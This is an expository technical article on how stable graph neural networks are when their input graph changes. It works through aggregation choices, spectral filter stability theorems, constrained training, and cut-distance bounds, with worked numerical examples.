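# Stability of graph neural networks to changes in the graph, and what it implies for out-of-distribution generalisation

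## Graph neural networks, small changes and distribution shift

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph with a list of numbers on each node and returns a value for each node or one for the whole graph. The nodes may be atoms and the edges chemical bonds, or the nodes papers and the edges citations. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) lists drug design, weather forecasting and combinatorial optimisation among the uses of GNNs.

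A GNN is stable if a small change in its input graph changes its output only a little. Stability is useful because graph data contain errors, such as a missing link or a wrongly recorded bond, and because a trained network usually has to work on graphs unlike its training graphs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accuracy on data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and stability seems a natural way to achieve it.

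### One layer by hand

A graph has $n$ nodes and an adjacency matrix $A$. The entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 (or the edge's weight, if edges have weights) if an edge joins $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. Each node $v$ has a feature vector $x_v$. *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks* (Levie, 2023) calls a graph together with its features a graph-signal.

Most GNNs in use work by message passing, in which each node updates its features from those of its neighbours. Starting from $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$, layer $t$ computes

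$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPD}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\Big),$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. UPD is usually a small neural network with learned weights. AGG, the aggregation, merges the neighbours' messages and must give the same result in whatever order they arrive. Sum and mean are both common. A third option, the normalised sum, divides the sum by $n$, the number of nodes in the whole graph.

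Consider a graph with four nodes $a, b, c, d$, whose single features are 1, 2, 6 and 4, and the edges $a$–$b$, $a$–$c$, $a$–$d$ and $b$–$c$. For simplicity, UPD returns the aggregate unchanged. Node $a$ has neighbours $b$, $c$ and $d$, so its sum is 2 + 6 + 4 = 12, its mean is 4 and its normalised sum is 3. We now delete the edge $a$–$c$ and recompute these values.

| Node | Sum | Mean | Normalised sum |
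|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 → 6 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 1.5 |
| b | 7 → 7 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 1.75 → 1.75 |
| c | 3 → 2 | 1.5 → 2 | 0.75 → 0.5 |
| d | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.25 → 0.25 |

The same edit changes the value at node $a$ by 6, 1 or 1.5, depending on the aggregation, and at node $c$ the mean goes up while the two sums go down. In general, if a node loses a neighbour with feature $x$, its sum falls by $x$ and its normalised sum by $x/n$. Its mean changes by $(m - x)/(k - 1)$, where $m$ is the old mean and $k$ the old number of neighbours, so the mean is more sensitive at nodes with few neighbours than at hubs.

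On four nodes, the normalised sum is the sum divided by 4, and the weights of the next layer could undo that division. The difference between the two matters only when $n$ varies. If $a$ and its three neighbours are part of a graph of 4,000 nodes, deleting the same edge still lowers the sum by 6 and the mean by 1, but it lowers the normalised sum by only 0.0015. This drop is small because the normalised sum at $a$ was only 0.003 to begin with, so the deletion still halves it.

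Adding layers spreads the change to more nodes. After a second layer, node $d$ also changes because its neighbour $a$ did, even though the edit did not touch $d$. The largest change at any node grows from 6 to 12 under the sum, stays at 1 under the mean and shrinks from 1.5 to 0.75 under the normalised sum.

All three layers multiply $x$ by a matrix. The sum is $Ax$, the mean is $D^{-1}Ax$ and the normalised sum is $(A/n)x$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees (numbers of neighbours). The matrix through which a GNN uses the graph is its graph operator. *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* (Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues, 2026) uses the signal-processing name "graph shift operator". Another common choice of operator is the Laplacian, $D - A$. Many stability proofs treat an edited edge as a change in the graph operator and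 bound the effect of that change on the output of the layers.

A theorem about "message passing" may not apply to the network somebody has trained, because theoretical work and practice tend to use different aggregations. Levie names sum, average and maximum as the typical choices but proves theorems for the normalised sum. *Generalization Bounds for Message Passing Networks on Mixture of Graphons* (2024) covers the mean and the normalised sum, but not sum, max or min.

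### Stability needs a distance

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. The function $3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3; the function $x^2$ on the whole number line has none, since it gets steeper without limit. For a GNN $\Phi$, stability means that some constant $L$ satisfies

$$\|\Phi(G, x) - \Phi(G', x')\| \le L \cdot d\big((G, x), (G', x')\big)$$

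for every pair of inputs in the class under study, where $d$ is a stated distance between graph-signals. (Learning theorists also call a training algorithm stable if swapping one training example barely changes the trained model. That is a different property.)

The inequality has to hold for the worst pair of inputs, so $L$ can be larger than ordinary inputs require. To address this, *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) studies how much the output changes across a distribution of node features, rather than for the worst features an opponent could pick.

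The magnification factor depends heavily on the choice of $d$. Suppose $d$ is the share of the $n^2$ adjacency entries that differ, and the output change is the average absolute change per node. In the four-node example, $d$ is 2/16, or 0.125, because each edge occupies two entries. The outputs change by 1.75 (sum), 0.375 (mean) and 0.4375 (normalised sum), which gives magnification factors of 14, 3 and 3.5.

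If no feature exceeds $r$ in size, one layer of normalised sum aggregation magnifies a change in the graph by at most $r$, whatever the number of nodes. Sum aggregation can magnify it by up to $rn$, so no single constant works for graphs of all sizes. Mean aggregation has no such constant either, because a node with two neighbours can lose one of them in a graph of any size, and that edge is a vanishing share of the adjacency matrix's entries as the graph grows.

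Whether an architecture is stable depends on the distance used, so a claim of stability is incomplete unless the distance is specified. If we count edited edges without dividing by $n^2$, and measure the largest change at any one node, then one layer of plain sum is stable at every graph size, because each edited edge changes a node's output by at most $r$. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) makes the same point with more mathematical machinery, proving that normalised-sum networks and mean networks are both Lipschitz, each with respect to a distance designed for its own aggregation.

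Levie gives two objections to comparing graphs by counting the edges that differ, a measure usually called edit distance. It puts graphs with different numbers of nodes far apart by definition, although in practice the output of most GNNs hardly changes when one node is added to a large graph. It also puts large graphs far apart when they differ only in accidental detail.

Random graphs show how loose a Lipschitz bound in terms of edit distance can be. Suppose we build two graphs on 1,000 nodes by tossing a fair coin for each pair of nodes to decide whether to connect them. The graphs disagree on about 250,000 of the 499,500 pairs, and relabelling the nodes barely reduces that number. But if every feature equals 1, a normalised-sum layer returns something close to 0.5 at every node of both graphs, and its outputs at a typical node differ by around 0.02. The bound is true here but useless,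 because it allows for a change many times larger than the one that occurs.

The other tool, testing whether two graphs are identical up to relabelling, has the opposite problem. Morris, Frasca and colleagues (2024) point out in *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* that such a test gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't measure how similar the graphs are.

Comparing graphs of different sizes requires deciding which large graph counts as the same as a given small one, a decision that edit counting does not require. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, build their theory around this decision. One option is to replace every node with several identical copies. Doubling the four-node graph this way raises the sum at node $a$ from 12 to 24, but leaves its mean at 4 and its normalised sum at 3. Another option is to pad the graph with isolated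 nodes whose features are zero. Adding four of these nodes leaves the sum at $a$ at 12, but lowers the normalised sum from 3 to 1.5.

Neither convention is right in general. For plain sets of numbers, Levin and colleagues show that a sum-based network suits padding and a mean-based one suits duplication, and that the better choice depends on the quantity to be learned. For graphs, they adopt duplication. Cut distance compares the edge weight between sets of nodes after the best matching of the two graphs. It in effect adopts duplication too, because it assigns distance zero to a graph and its duplicated copy.

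### Dense and sparse graphs

A family of graphs with $n$ nodes is dense if its edge count grows like $n^2$, and sparse if it grows more slowly. *Metrics for sparse graphs* (Bollobás and Riordan, 2007) contrasts the dense case with graphs that have on the order of $n$ edges. Doubling the number of nodes multiplies the number of edges by about four in the dense case and by about two in the other. Strictly, the terms describe how a family grows, so they don't apply to a single 30-node graph.

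Most graphs that people want predictions about are sparse, including molecules, citation networks and road networks. A carbon atom, for example, has at most four bonds, however large the molecule. By contrast, a table of correlations between every pair of 500 share prices is a dense weighted graph.

This is awkward for the theory, because dividing by $n$ keeps outputs at a sensible scale when each node is joined to a fixed share of all the others. When each node has four neighbours, the normalised sum shrinks towards zero as the graph grows, as it did for node $a$ among 4,000 nodes. Many of the proofs also rely on graphons, which are continuous limits of dense graphs. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?*, use $A/n$ as their default operator and state that their theory is for dense graphs.

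### Tasks and kinds of shift

In a node-level task, the network labels each node, for instance assigning a subject area to every paper in a citation network. In a graph-level task, it makes one prediction for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating. A graph-level network needs one more step, the readout, which merges the final features of all nodes into a single vector. The readout can itself be a sum or a mean, so the problem with graph size can recur there even if every earlier layer is stable.

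*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for graph OOD methods, divides distribution shifts into covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays fixed, and concept shift, where that conditional probability changes. Three forms of covariate shift on graphs recur in the research on stability.

**Size shift** means that test graphs differ from training graphs in node count. One GOOD data set contains sentences converted into grammar graphs. Its training graphs have 1 to 7 nodes and its test graphs have 15 to 56, according to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024).

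**Generator shift** means that the test graphs come from a different random process than the training graphs. Zhu and colleagues can create it in a controlled way because they specify the random model and then perturb it. Outside simulation, nobody knows the process. The closest common case is drug screening, where chemists train a model on molecules built around some core structures (scaffolds) and then apply it to compounds built around others. Such a change usually brings some size shift and some feature shift too.

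**Feature shift** changes the numbers attached to the nodes but not the edges between them. Gui and colleagues include graphs made from coloured images of handwritten digits, in which the training and test digits have different colours.

Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule. A bank that widens its definition of fraud changes the labels on its transaction graph without changing the graph itself. Stability cannot help here, because a network that returns the same output for the same graph must be wrong under one of the two definitions. Gui and colleagues build a milder version, in which a colour is associated with one digit in the training data and another in the test data. They concede that this unavoidably shifts the inputs somewhat too.

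In node-level tasks, distribution shift can occur within a single graph. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat well-connected nodes as in-distribution and poorly connected ones as the shifted test set. In another test, they train on papers from 2010 or earlier and evaluate on papers from 2017 onwards. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports distribution shift in nearly every field it covers, though each field has a different name for it.

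### The question

Stability alone does not ensure that a graph neural network stays accurate on new graphs. A network that returns zero for every graph is perfectly stable but makes no useful predictions. The new graphs also have to be close to the training graphs in the same distance that the stability result uses, and $L$ has to be small enough for the bound to rule something out. In addition, the correct answers have to vary gently in that distance. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) adopts this condition from Levin and colleagues, requiring the model and the target to be continuous in the same metric. If two nearly identical molecules have opposite effects, a very stable network will get one of them wrong.

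Guo and colleagues deleted half the edges at random from four graphs used for node classification, and a graph attention network (a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour) lost an average of 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. On BACE, a set of molecules, the same architecture scored 62.9 on a random test split and 48.1 on molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds, where random guessing scores 50. These are different tasks on different graphs, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause, and the text-derived features in the first test may be enough to predict many of the labels without any edges. Still, an architecture that loses little accuracy after a large random edit on one task can do no better than chance after a realistic shift on another. As of August 2026, *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) still lists as an open question which measurable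 properties of graphs control transfer between different sizes and local structures.

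## Proofs about small edits to a fixed graph

Suppose the nodes of a graph are films and the edge weights measure how similarly people rate them. The list of films is certain, but the weights are estimates from a limited set of ratings, so the graph in use always differs a little from the true one. One family of stability proofs covers this situation, where the nodes stay the same, the edges change slightly, and the network keeps its learned weights. Early proofs mostly concerned networks with hand-designed filters. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, proved a version for networks that learn their filters, and much of the later work starts from their theorem.

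### Filters act on one eigenvalue at a time

These proofs write each layer as a graph filter, which is a polynomial in the graph operator $S$:

$$H(S)x = h_0x + h_1Sx + h_2S^2x + \dots + h_KS^Kx.$$

The network learns the coefficients $h_k$. The term $S^kx$ brings in information from nodes up to $k$ steps away. The plain sum layer from the previous section is the filter with $S = A$, $h_1 = 1$ and all other coefficients zero.

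An eigenvector of $S$ is a pattern of node values that $S$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. If $Sv = \lambda v$, then $S^kv = \lambda^kv$, so

$$H(S)v = h(\lambda)v, \qquad h(\lambda) = h_0 + h_1\lambda + \dots + h_K\lambda^K.$$

When $S$ is symmetric, every feature vector is a sum of eigenvectors of $S$. The filter multiplies each eigenvector in the sum by $h(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The function $h$, called the frequency response, depends only on the learned coefficients, and the graph determines the eigenvalues at which $h$ is evaluated.

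For example, the Laplacian of the four-node graph with edges $a$–$b$, $a$–$c$, $a$–$d$ and $b$–$c$ has eigenvalues 0, 1, 3 and 4. The pattern for 0 is constant, (1, 1, 1, 1), the pattern for 3 is (0, 1, −1, 0), and the pattern for 4 is (3, −1, −1, −1), which changes sharply between $a$ and its neighbours. Large Laplacian eigenvalues always belong to patterns that vary sharply across edges. The features (1, 2, 6, 4) are the sum of 3.25 times the constant pattern, −2 times the pattern for 3 and −0.75 times the pattern for 4. The filter $h(\lambda) = 1 - \lambda/4$ keeps the constant part, a quarter of the part at 3 and none of the part at 4. The output is (3.25, 2.75, 3.75, 3.25), a smoothed version of the input.

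Deleting the edge $a$–$c$ changes the eigenvectors and moves the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The same filter now returns (2, 2.75, 5, 3.25). A stability proof has to bound both the shift of the eigenvalues and the rotation of the eigenvectors.

### Absolute and relative changes

The obvious way to measure an edit is as an absolute perturbation. We write the new operator as $\hat S = S + E$, with the nodes relabelled to make $E$ as small as possible. The size of the edit is the operator norm $\|E\|$, the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch a vector.

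Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks*, object that measuring an edit by its absolute size ignores the structure of the graph. They compare two edits of the same absolute size to a graph made of two disconnected communities. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the graph's operator leaves the communities disconnected, whereas adding the same multiple of the reversed identity (ones on the other diagonal) connects them.

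A relative perturbation has the form

$$\hat S = S + ES + SE,$$

again with the best relabelling and with $\|E\|$ as the size. Multiplying by $S$ ties the change to the existing weights, so well-connected parts of the graph can change more than weakly connected ones. Ruiz and colleagues argue that this suits graphs of estimated correlations, like the film graph, because the estimation error grows with the correlation itself.

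The relative model suits missing links less well. Deleting a single edge of weight 1 changes the Laplacian by an absolute size of 2, whatever the size of the graph. The relative size can also stay large. A node's diagonal entry in the Laplacian is its degree, so cutting a node's last link takes that entry from 1 to 0. The node's row of $S$ has length $\sqrt 2$, so the relative model can produce this drop only if $\|E\|$ is at least $1/(2\sqrt2)$, or about 0.35. A theorem about small $\varepsilon$ is therefore of little use for an edit that isolates a node, however large the graph.

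### The theorem and its constant

Each way of measuring the change comes with a condition on the filters. For absolute changes, the slope of $h$ must be at most some constant $C$. For relative changes, Gama and colleagues require the filters to be integral Lipschitz, meaning that for all $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$,

$$|h(\lambda_2) - h(\lambda_1)| \le C\,\frac{|\lambda_2 - \lambda_1|}{|\lambda_1 + \lambda_2|/2}.$$

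This implies $|\lambda h'(\lambda)| \le C$, so the response can change very fast near zero but must flatten out as the eigenvalue $\lambda$ grows. The most it can change between $\lambda = 100$ and $\lambda = 200$ is the same as between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$.

Only constant polynomials meet this condition on the whole number line. But as Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge, every polynomial meets it for some $C$ on a bounded range of eigenvalues, so the size of $C$ is what matters. For example, the filter $(\lambda/\lambda_{\max})^K$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, has $C = K$ on the range from 0 to $\lambda_{\max}$. Filters with larger $K$ reach further across the graph, and can thus be more sensitive to edits.

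Consider a network $\Phi$ with $T$ layers, $F$ features per node in each hidden layer, and one feature per node at the input and the output. If the edit has size at most $\varepsilon$, Gama and colleagues prove that

$$\|\Phi(S,\cdot) - \Phi(\hat S,\cdot)\| \le \Delta\, T F^{T-1}\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The left side is the largest difference in output over all feature vectors of length 1, after the best relabelling. The operator must be symmetric, no filter may amplify ($|h(\lambda)| \le 1$), and the nonlinearity between layers must not magnify differences. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, satisfies the last condition. The factor $\Delta$ depends on the kind of change, with $n$ the number of nodes:

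| Change to the graph | Condition on the filters | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Slope at most $C$ | $C(1+\delta\sqrt n)$ |
| Relative | Integral Lipschitz with constant $C$ | $2C(1+\delta\sqrt n)$ |
| Relative, with $E$ close to a multiple of the identity | Integral Lipschitz with constant $C$ | $2C$ |

The last row covers edits in which all edge weights grow, or all shrink, by nearly the same percentage.

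The number $\delta$ measures how far the eigenvectors of $E$ point away from those of $S$. It is defined as $\delta = (\|U - V\| + 1)^2 - 1$, where $U$ and $V$ are the matrices of eigenvectors of $E$ and $S$. It is 0 when the two matrices are equal and never exceeds 8. Training can influence $C$ but not $\delta$, which depends only on the graph and the edit.

The proof for a single filter expands $(S+E)^k$ and keeps the terms with one factor of $E$. It then applies the result to an eigenvector $v_i$ of $S$ and splits $Ev_i$ into a part along $v_i$ and a remainder of size at most $\delta\varepsilon$. In the absolute case, the part along $v_i$ contributes the slope of $h$ at $\lambda_i$. The remainder contributes slopes of $h$ between pairs of eigenvalues, each at most $C$. Summing the remainders over all $n$ eigenvectors gives the factor $\sqrt n$.

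The factor $T$ arises because each layer adds a new error and passes on earlier ones. Each layer after the first also sums $F$ filtered features, which gives the factor $F^{T-1}$. With three layers and 64 features, $TF^{T-1}$ is 12,288. Part of that number only reflects scale, since the same sums can make the outputs $F^{T-1}$ times larger.

Even for one filter, the worst-case constant is large. The film graph in the experiments of Gama and colleagues has 1,582 nodes, so with $\delta = 8$ the relative bound is about $638\,C\varepsilon$. A filter that never amplifies turns an input of length 1 into an output of length at most 1, so its outputs on the original and edited graphs can differ by at most 2, however large the edit. With $C = 1$, the bound improves on this trivial limit only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.3%.

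The bound in the last row of the table depends on graph size, even though its leading constant is $2C$, because the proof leaves a term $2C\sqrt n\,\varepsilon^2$ inside $O(\varepsilon^2)$. With a million nodes and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that term is ten times the leading one. The dependence on $n$ is negligible only when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt n$.

### When every weight grows by 1%

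If every edge weight grows by 1%, then $\hat S = 1.01\,S$. The eigenvectors don't change, so $\delta = 0$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $1.01\lambda$. An eigenvalue of 1 moves by 0.01, while an eigenvalue of 100 moves by 1.

Suppose a filter has to pass a pattern at eigenvalue 100 ($h = 1$) and block another at 101 ($h = 0$). After the 1% growth, the first pattern moves to 101, where the filter blocks it, so its output falls from 1 to 0 even though the edit changed nothing of substance. The integral Lipschitz condition rules out such a filter unless $C$ is at least 100.5. With $C = 1$, the response can differ by only 0.01 between eigenvalues 100 and 101, but by 0.67 between 0.1 and 0.2. Gama and colleagues conclude that a linear filter cannot both be stable and separate patterns at high eigenvalues.

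The same edit also tests the depth factor. Take $T$ layers with one feature each and the filter $\lambda/\lambda_{\max}$, for which $C = 1$. In a connected graph, the adjacency matrix's top eigenvector has only positive entries, so ReLU does not change it. With this eigenvector as input, the edit multiplies the output by $1.01^T$, an increase of about $T$ per cent. A 1% growth corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.005$, and the theorem gives $2 \times T \times 0.005$, which is also $T$ per cent, so the bound is exact to first order. Ruiz and colleagues restate the theorem with a constant that lacks the factor $T$. Their version would allow a change of only 1% here at any depth, so it cannot be right for networks of more than one layer.

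The effect of increasing every edge weight by 1% depends on the operator. Mean aggregation divides by the total weight at each node, so the increase cancels and the output does not change. Operators that divide by degree also keep their eigenvalues between −1 and 1. The conflict between stability and separation is sharpest for unnormalised operators on graphs with hubs, because the largest eigenvalue of an unnormalised Laplacian exceeds the largest degree.

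### What the nonlinearity is supposed to recover

Gama and colleagues argue that a GNN avoids the dilemma through its nonlinearity, which moves part of a high-eigenvalue pattern to low eigenvalues, where the next layer can process it with a stable filter. In the four-node graph, ReLU turns the eigenvalue-4 pattern (3, −1, −1, −1) into (3, 0, 0, 0), which equals 0.75 times the original pattern plus 0.75 times the constant pattern, which has eigenvalue 0. ReLU also gives the pattern at eigenvalue 3 a constant part. If the two inputs have length 1, the constant parts are 0.22 and 0.18, so a filter that responds only near zero can distinguish them.

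This is only an illustration. Gama and colleagues prove that the network is stable, but not that two different high-eigenvalue patterns always remain distinguishable after the nonlinearity, or by what margin. Ruiz and colleagues concede that "we cannot control what shape the signal will have" at that point and expect only that the results will probably differ. ReLU may also leave the features unchanged. For example, (8, 4, 4, 4) contains the same pattern at eigenvalue 4, but all its values are positive, so ReLU has no effect unless an earlier filter removes the constant part.

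The experiments do not isolate the mechanism either. Gama and colleagues predict users' ratings of *Star Wars* from their ratings of other films in MovieLens-100k, a set of 100,000 ratings from 1 to 5. Their linear filter and their ordinary GNN both have a root-mean-square error of 0.84 rating points. The GNN has a single filtering layer followed by a readout at the target node, so no later graph filter could pick up what the nonlinearity moved. Ruiz and colleagues test a two-layer GNN on the six most-rated films. Its error is 0.964, compared with 1.054 for a linear filter and 1.050 for a one-layer GNN. But the two-layer network has about 10,000 parameters and the other two have 384 each, so size alone might explain the gain.

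### Training for stability

Ordinary training puts no limit on $C$. In *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019), Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro add a penalty on the largest value of $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$ to the training loss. On the *Star Wars* task, the penalty barely changes the error, which is 0.8655 with it and 0.8640 without, compared with a spread of about 0.17 between random splits of the data. When they test the same networks on five other films, the penalised network loses less accuracy on each. Too strong a penalty would push all filter coefficients to zero.

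In the longer paper, Gama and colleagues train with a similar penalty and then disturb the film graph more realistically, by estimating the correlations from smaller shares of the ratings. The penalised network's outputs change about a tenth as much as the ordinary GNN's. The theoretical bounds are well above the measured changes for every network they try. Gama and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the eigenvector factor, which has to cover every graph and every edit. The bounds are also loose because they assume the worst-case node features, an assumption that Zhang and Zhang's analysis avoids.

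A penalty lowers $C$ but does not guarantee a particular level of stability. In *Training Stable Graph Neural Networks Through Constrained Learning*, Cerviño, Ruiz and Ribeiro (2021) instead minimise the usual loss under the constraint that the average loss on randomly perturbed graphs exceeds the average loss on the original graph by at most a chosen amount. A multiplier on the constraint rises while the network violates it and falls once the network satisfies it. In their MovieLens experiment, the training perturbations have relative size up to 0.2, and the permitted gap in loss is 0.05. The table gives the test error in rating points, averaged over ten random splits.

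| Size of relative change | One layer, ordinary | One layer, constrained | Two layers, ordinary | Two layers, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| 0.1 | 0.863 | 0.847 | 0.940 | 0.832 |
| 0.2 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 1.123 | 0.848 |
| 0.5 | 1.018 | 0.939 | 2.033 | 0.950 |

At size 0.5, the ordinary two-layer network does worse than always answering 3, which would give an error of at most 2 on this scale. The constrained version stays usable, even though the change is more than twice as large as any in its training. The ordinary one-layer network also degrades far less than the ordinary two-layer one, which is consistent with the factor $TF^{T-1}$.

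The constraint applies to the average loss, so it guarantees nothing about the worst edit or individual outputs. The test edits also come from the same random procedure as the training edits. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a network can learn to tolerate a kind of noise that its designer can simulate.

Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*, limit each filter's frequency response $h$ directly, without assuming a particular noise model. Limiting the size of $h$ controls the response to changed node features, and limiting its slope controls the response to a changed graph. After each training step, they project every filter back to one that satisfies the limit at a list of eigenvalues, because a multiplier method does not guarantee that the final network satisfies its constraint. To cover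 many graphs at once, they sample these eigenvalues from a range that contains the eigenvalues of all the graphs. For unweighted graphs with $n$ nodes, the range from $-n+1$ to $n$ is always wide enough. Because the eigenvalues are sampled, the limit is guaranteed only with high probability and only for most eigenvalues.

### More flexible networks have weaker guarantees

A graph filter applies the same coefficient $h_k$ everywhere in the graph. Other architectures, such as attention networks, let the weights vary between nodes or edges. Gao, Prorok and Isufi (2023), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Representational Capacity in Graph Neural Networks*, put more than twenty architectures into one framework by replacing each number $h_k$ with a matrix of weights $\Phi^{(k)}$. Their bounds depend on how well the eigenvectors of these matrices line up with those of $S$. Writing $\mu$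 for the misalignment (0 if they coincide, below 1 otherwise), the constants for one filter under relative changes are:

| Weight matrices | Examples | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Same eigenvectors as $S$ | Graph convolutional networks | $2\sqrt n\,C$ |
| Same eigenvectors as one another, but not as $S$ | Attention networks | $2\sqrt n\,(1+n\mu)\,C$ |
| No restriction | Hybrids of convolution and attention | $2\sqrt n\,(1+2n\mu)\,C$ |

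On 100 nodes with $\mu = 0.1$, these come to $20C$, $220C$ and $420C$. A larger upper bound does not prove that a network is less stable, so the ordering needs experimental support. Gao and colleagues ran three tests. The first is to identify which of ten communities a signal started in, on random graphs of 100 nodes where the chance of an edge is 0.8 within a community and 0.2 between communities. The second is the MovieLens task. In both, the unrestricted network is the most accurate on the original graph and the least accurate under large perturbations, while the convolutional type shows the opposite pattern. The third is to recognise texts by Edgar Allan Poe from a graph of function words. The convolutional type is best at this even without a perturbation, so extra flexibility brings no benefit on this task.

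Gao and colleagues measure "representational capacity" by the number of free parameters, which they describe as a proxy. Their proof also keeps the matrices $\Phi^{(k)}$ fixed while the graph changes. An attention network computes its weights from node features, and from the second layer on, an edit to the graph changes those features too. The bound omits this effect. Gao and colleagues restrict their conclusions to small relative changes and exclude the removal of links or nodes.

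### Bounds in terms of which edges change

A bound in terms of $\|E\|$ is hard to use even when we know which links in a graph are doubtful, because finding the exact relative size of the change means searching over all relabellings of the nodes. Ruiz and colleagues suggest the ratio $\|S - \hat S\|/\|S\|$ as a substitute, but it can mislead. For example, removing one link from a star with one hub and 999 outer nodes changes the Laplacian by a matrix of norm 2. The original Laplacian has norm 1,000, so the ratio is 0.002, but the true relative size is at least 0.35 because the edit isolates a node. Gama and colleagues had warned against this kind of global ratio because strong connections in one part of a graph can hide large changes in another.

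In *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021) bound the change in a filter's output in terms of the degrees of the nodes at the ends of each added or deleted edge and how close together the edits are. Edits change the output least when they are between high-degree nodes and spread across the graph.

Deleting an edge changes the operator $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, a symmetric variant of mean aggregation, more when the edge's endpoints have low degree. The entry for an edge between $u$ and $v$ is $1/\sqrt{d_ud_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of the two nodes. If both nodes have 100 neighbours, deleting the edge removes an entry of 0.01 and raises the other entries at those nodes by about 0.5%. If both have only two neighbours, the deletion removes an entry of 0.5 and raises each node's remaining entry by about 41%.

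The edge-based approach handles deletions and additions directly and identifies where in a graph errors do the most harm. It is therefore more practical than the spectral theorem for sparse, unweighted graphs such as molecules, although its results for molecules are discouraging, because errors do the most harm at low-degree nodes and nearly every atom has a low degree. The spectral theorem is more useful when many weights shift slightly at once, as in a graph of estimated correlations, and it shows which property of the learned filters to control. Both approaches compare two graphs on the same set of nodes, so neither applies when the test graph is larger than the training graph.

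## Proofs about graphs of any size, using cut distance

Cut distance can compare graphs of different sizes, such as one with 500 nodes and one with 5,000, by representing each graph as a function on the unit square and comparing the functions. Levie proved that message passing with normalised-sum aggregation is Lipschitz in this distance, without assuming that the graphs come from any particular random model.

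### Graphs as functions on a square

A graphon is a symmetric function $W$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of points $x, y$ in the interval $[0,1]$. The points represent nodes, and $W(x,y)$ is the weight of the edge between them. A graphon can also be used to generate random graphs, by picking $n$ points at random and joining each pair $x, y$ with probability $W(x,y)$. The constant graphon ½ gives the coin-toss graphs from the first section.

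Every finite graph has a step graphon $W_G$. To build it, we cut $[0,1]$ into $n$ equal intervals, one per node, and give the square for nodes $u$ and $v$ the value $A_{uv}$. The four-node graph from the earlier sections has four edges, so its graphon is a four-by-four grid with 1 on eight squares and 0 on the other eight. If we replace every node with two copies and place the copies next to each other, each interval is cut in half but the graphon stays the same, so a graph and its duplicated version are at cut distance zero.

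### Cut distance

The cut norm of a function $U$ on the square is

$$\|U\|_\square = \sup_{S,T\subseteq[0,1]}\left|\int_S\int_T U(x,y)\,dy\,dx\right|.$$

For two graphs on the same $n$ nodes, $\|W_G - W_{G'}\|_\square$ is the largest difference between the graphs in total edge weight from $S$ to $T$, over all node sets $S$ and $T$, divided by $n^2$. An extra edge and a missing edge between the same two sets cancel, whereas an edit count would include both.

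Cut distance is the cut norm after the best matching of the nodes:

$$\delta_\square(W,V) = \inf_\varphi \|W - V^\varphi\|_\square,\qquad V^\varphi(x,y) = V(\varphi(x),\varphi(y)).$$

Here $\varphi$ rearranges the interval without stretching any part of it. It may split a node and match the pieces to different nodes, so we can compare graphs of different sizes. For example, suppose we add one node to a graph of $n$ nodes. Each old node's interval shrinks from $1/n$ to $1/(n+1)$, and we can match all the leftover pieces to the new node. The graphs then differ only where $x$ or $y$ lies in those pieces, so the distance is at most $2/(n+1)$. For 1,000 nodes that is below 0.002, however many edges the new node has.

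In *Convergent Sequences of Dense Graphs I*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2006) introduced a cut distance for graphs of different sizes. They proved that a sequence of graphs converges in this distance exactly when the density of every small pattern, such as an edge or a triangle, converges.

Adding or deleting an edge changes two of the $n^2$ squares by 1, so the graph moves by at most $2/n^2$ in cut distance. It moves by exactly that much, because the total edge weight changes by $2/n^2$ and rearranging the nodes doesn't affect the total. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, deleting one edge moves the graph by 0.000002.

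Two independent coin-toss graphs on $n = 1{,}000$ nodes disagree on about half of all node pairs, but their cut distance is at most about 0.045. Let $D$ be the difference of their adjacency matrices and $\|D\|$ its operator norm. For any sets of nodes $S$ and $T$, the sum of $D$ over $S \times T$ is at most $n\|D\|$, so the cut distance is at most $\|D\|/n$. The entries of $D$ average zero and have variance ½, and the norm of such a random matrix is close to $\sqrt{2n}$. The cut distance is therefore at most about $\sqrt{2/n}$, which tends to zero as the graphs grow.

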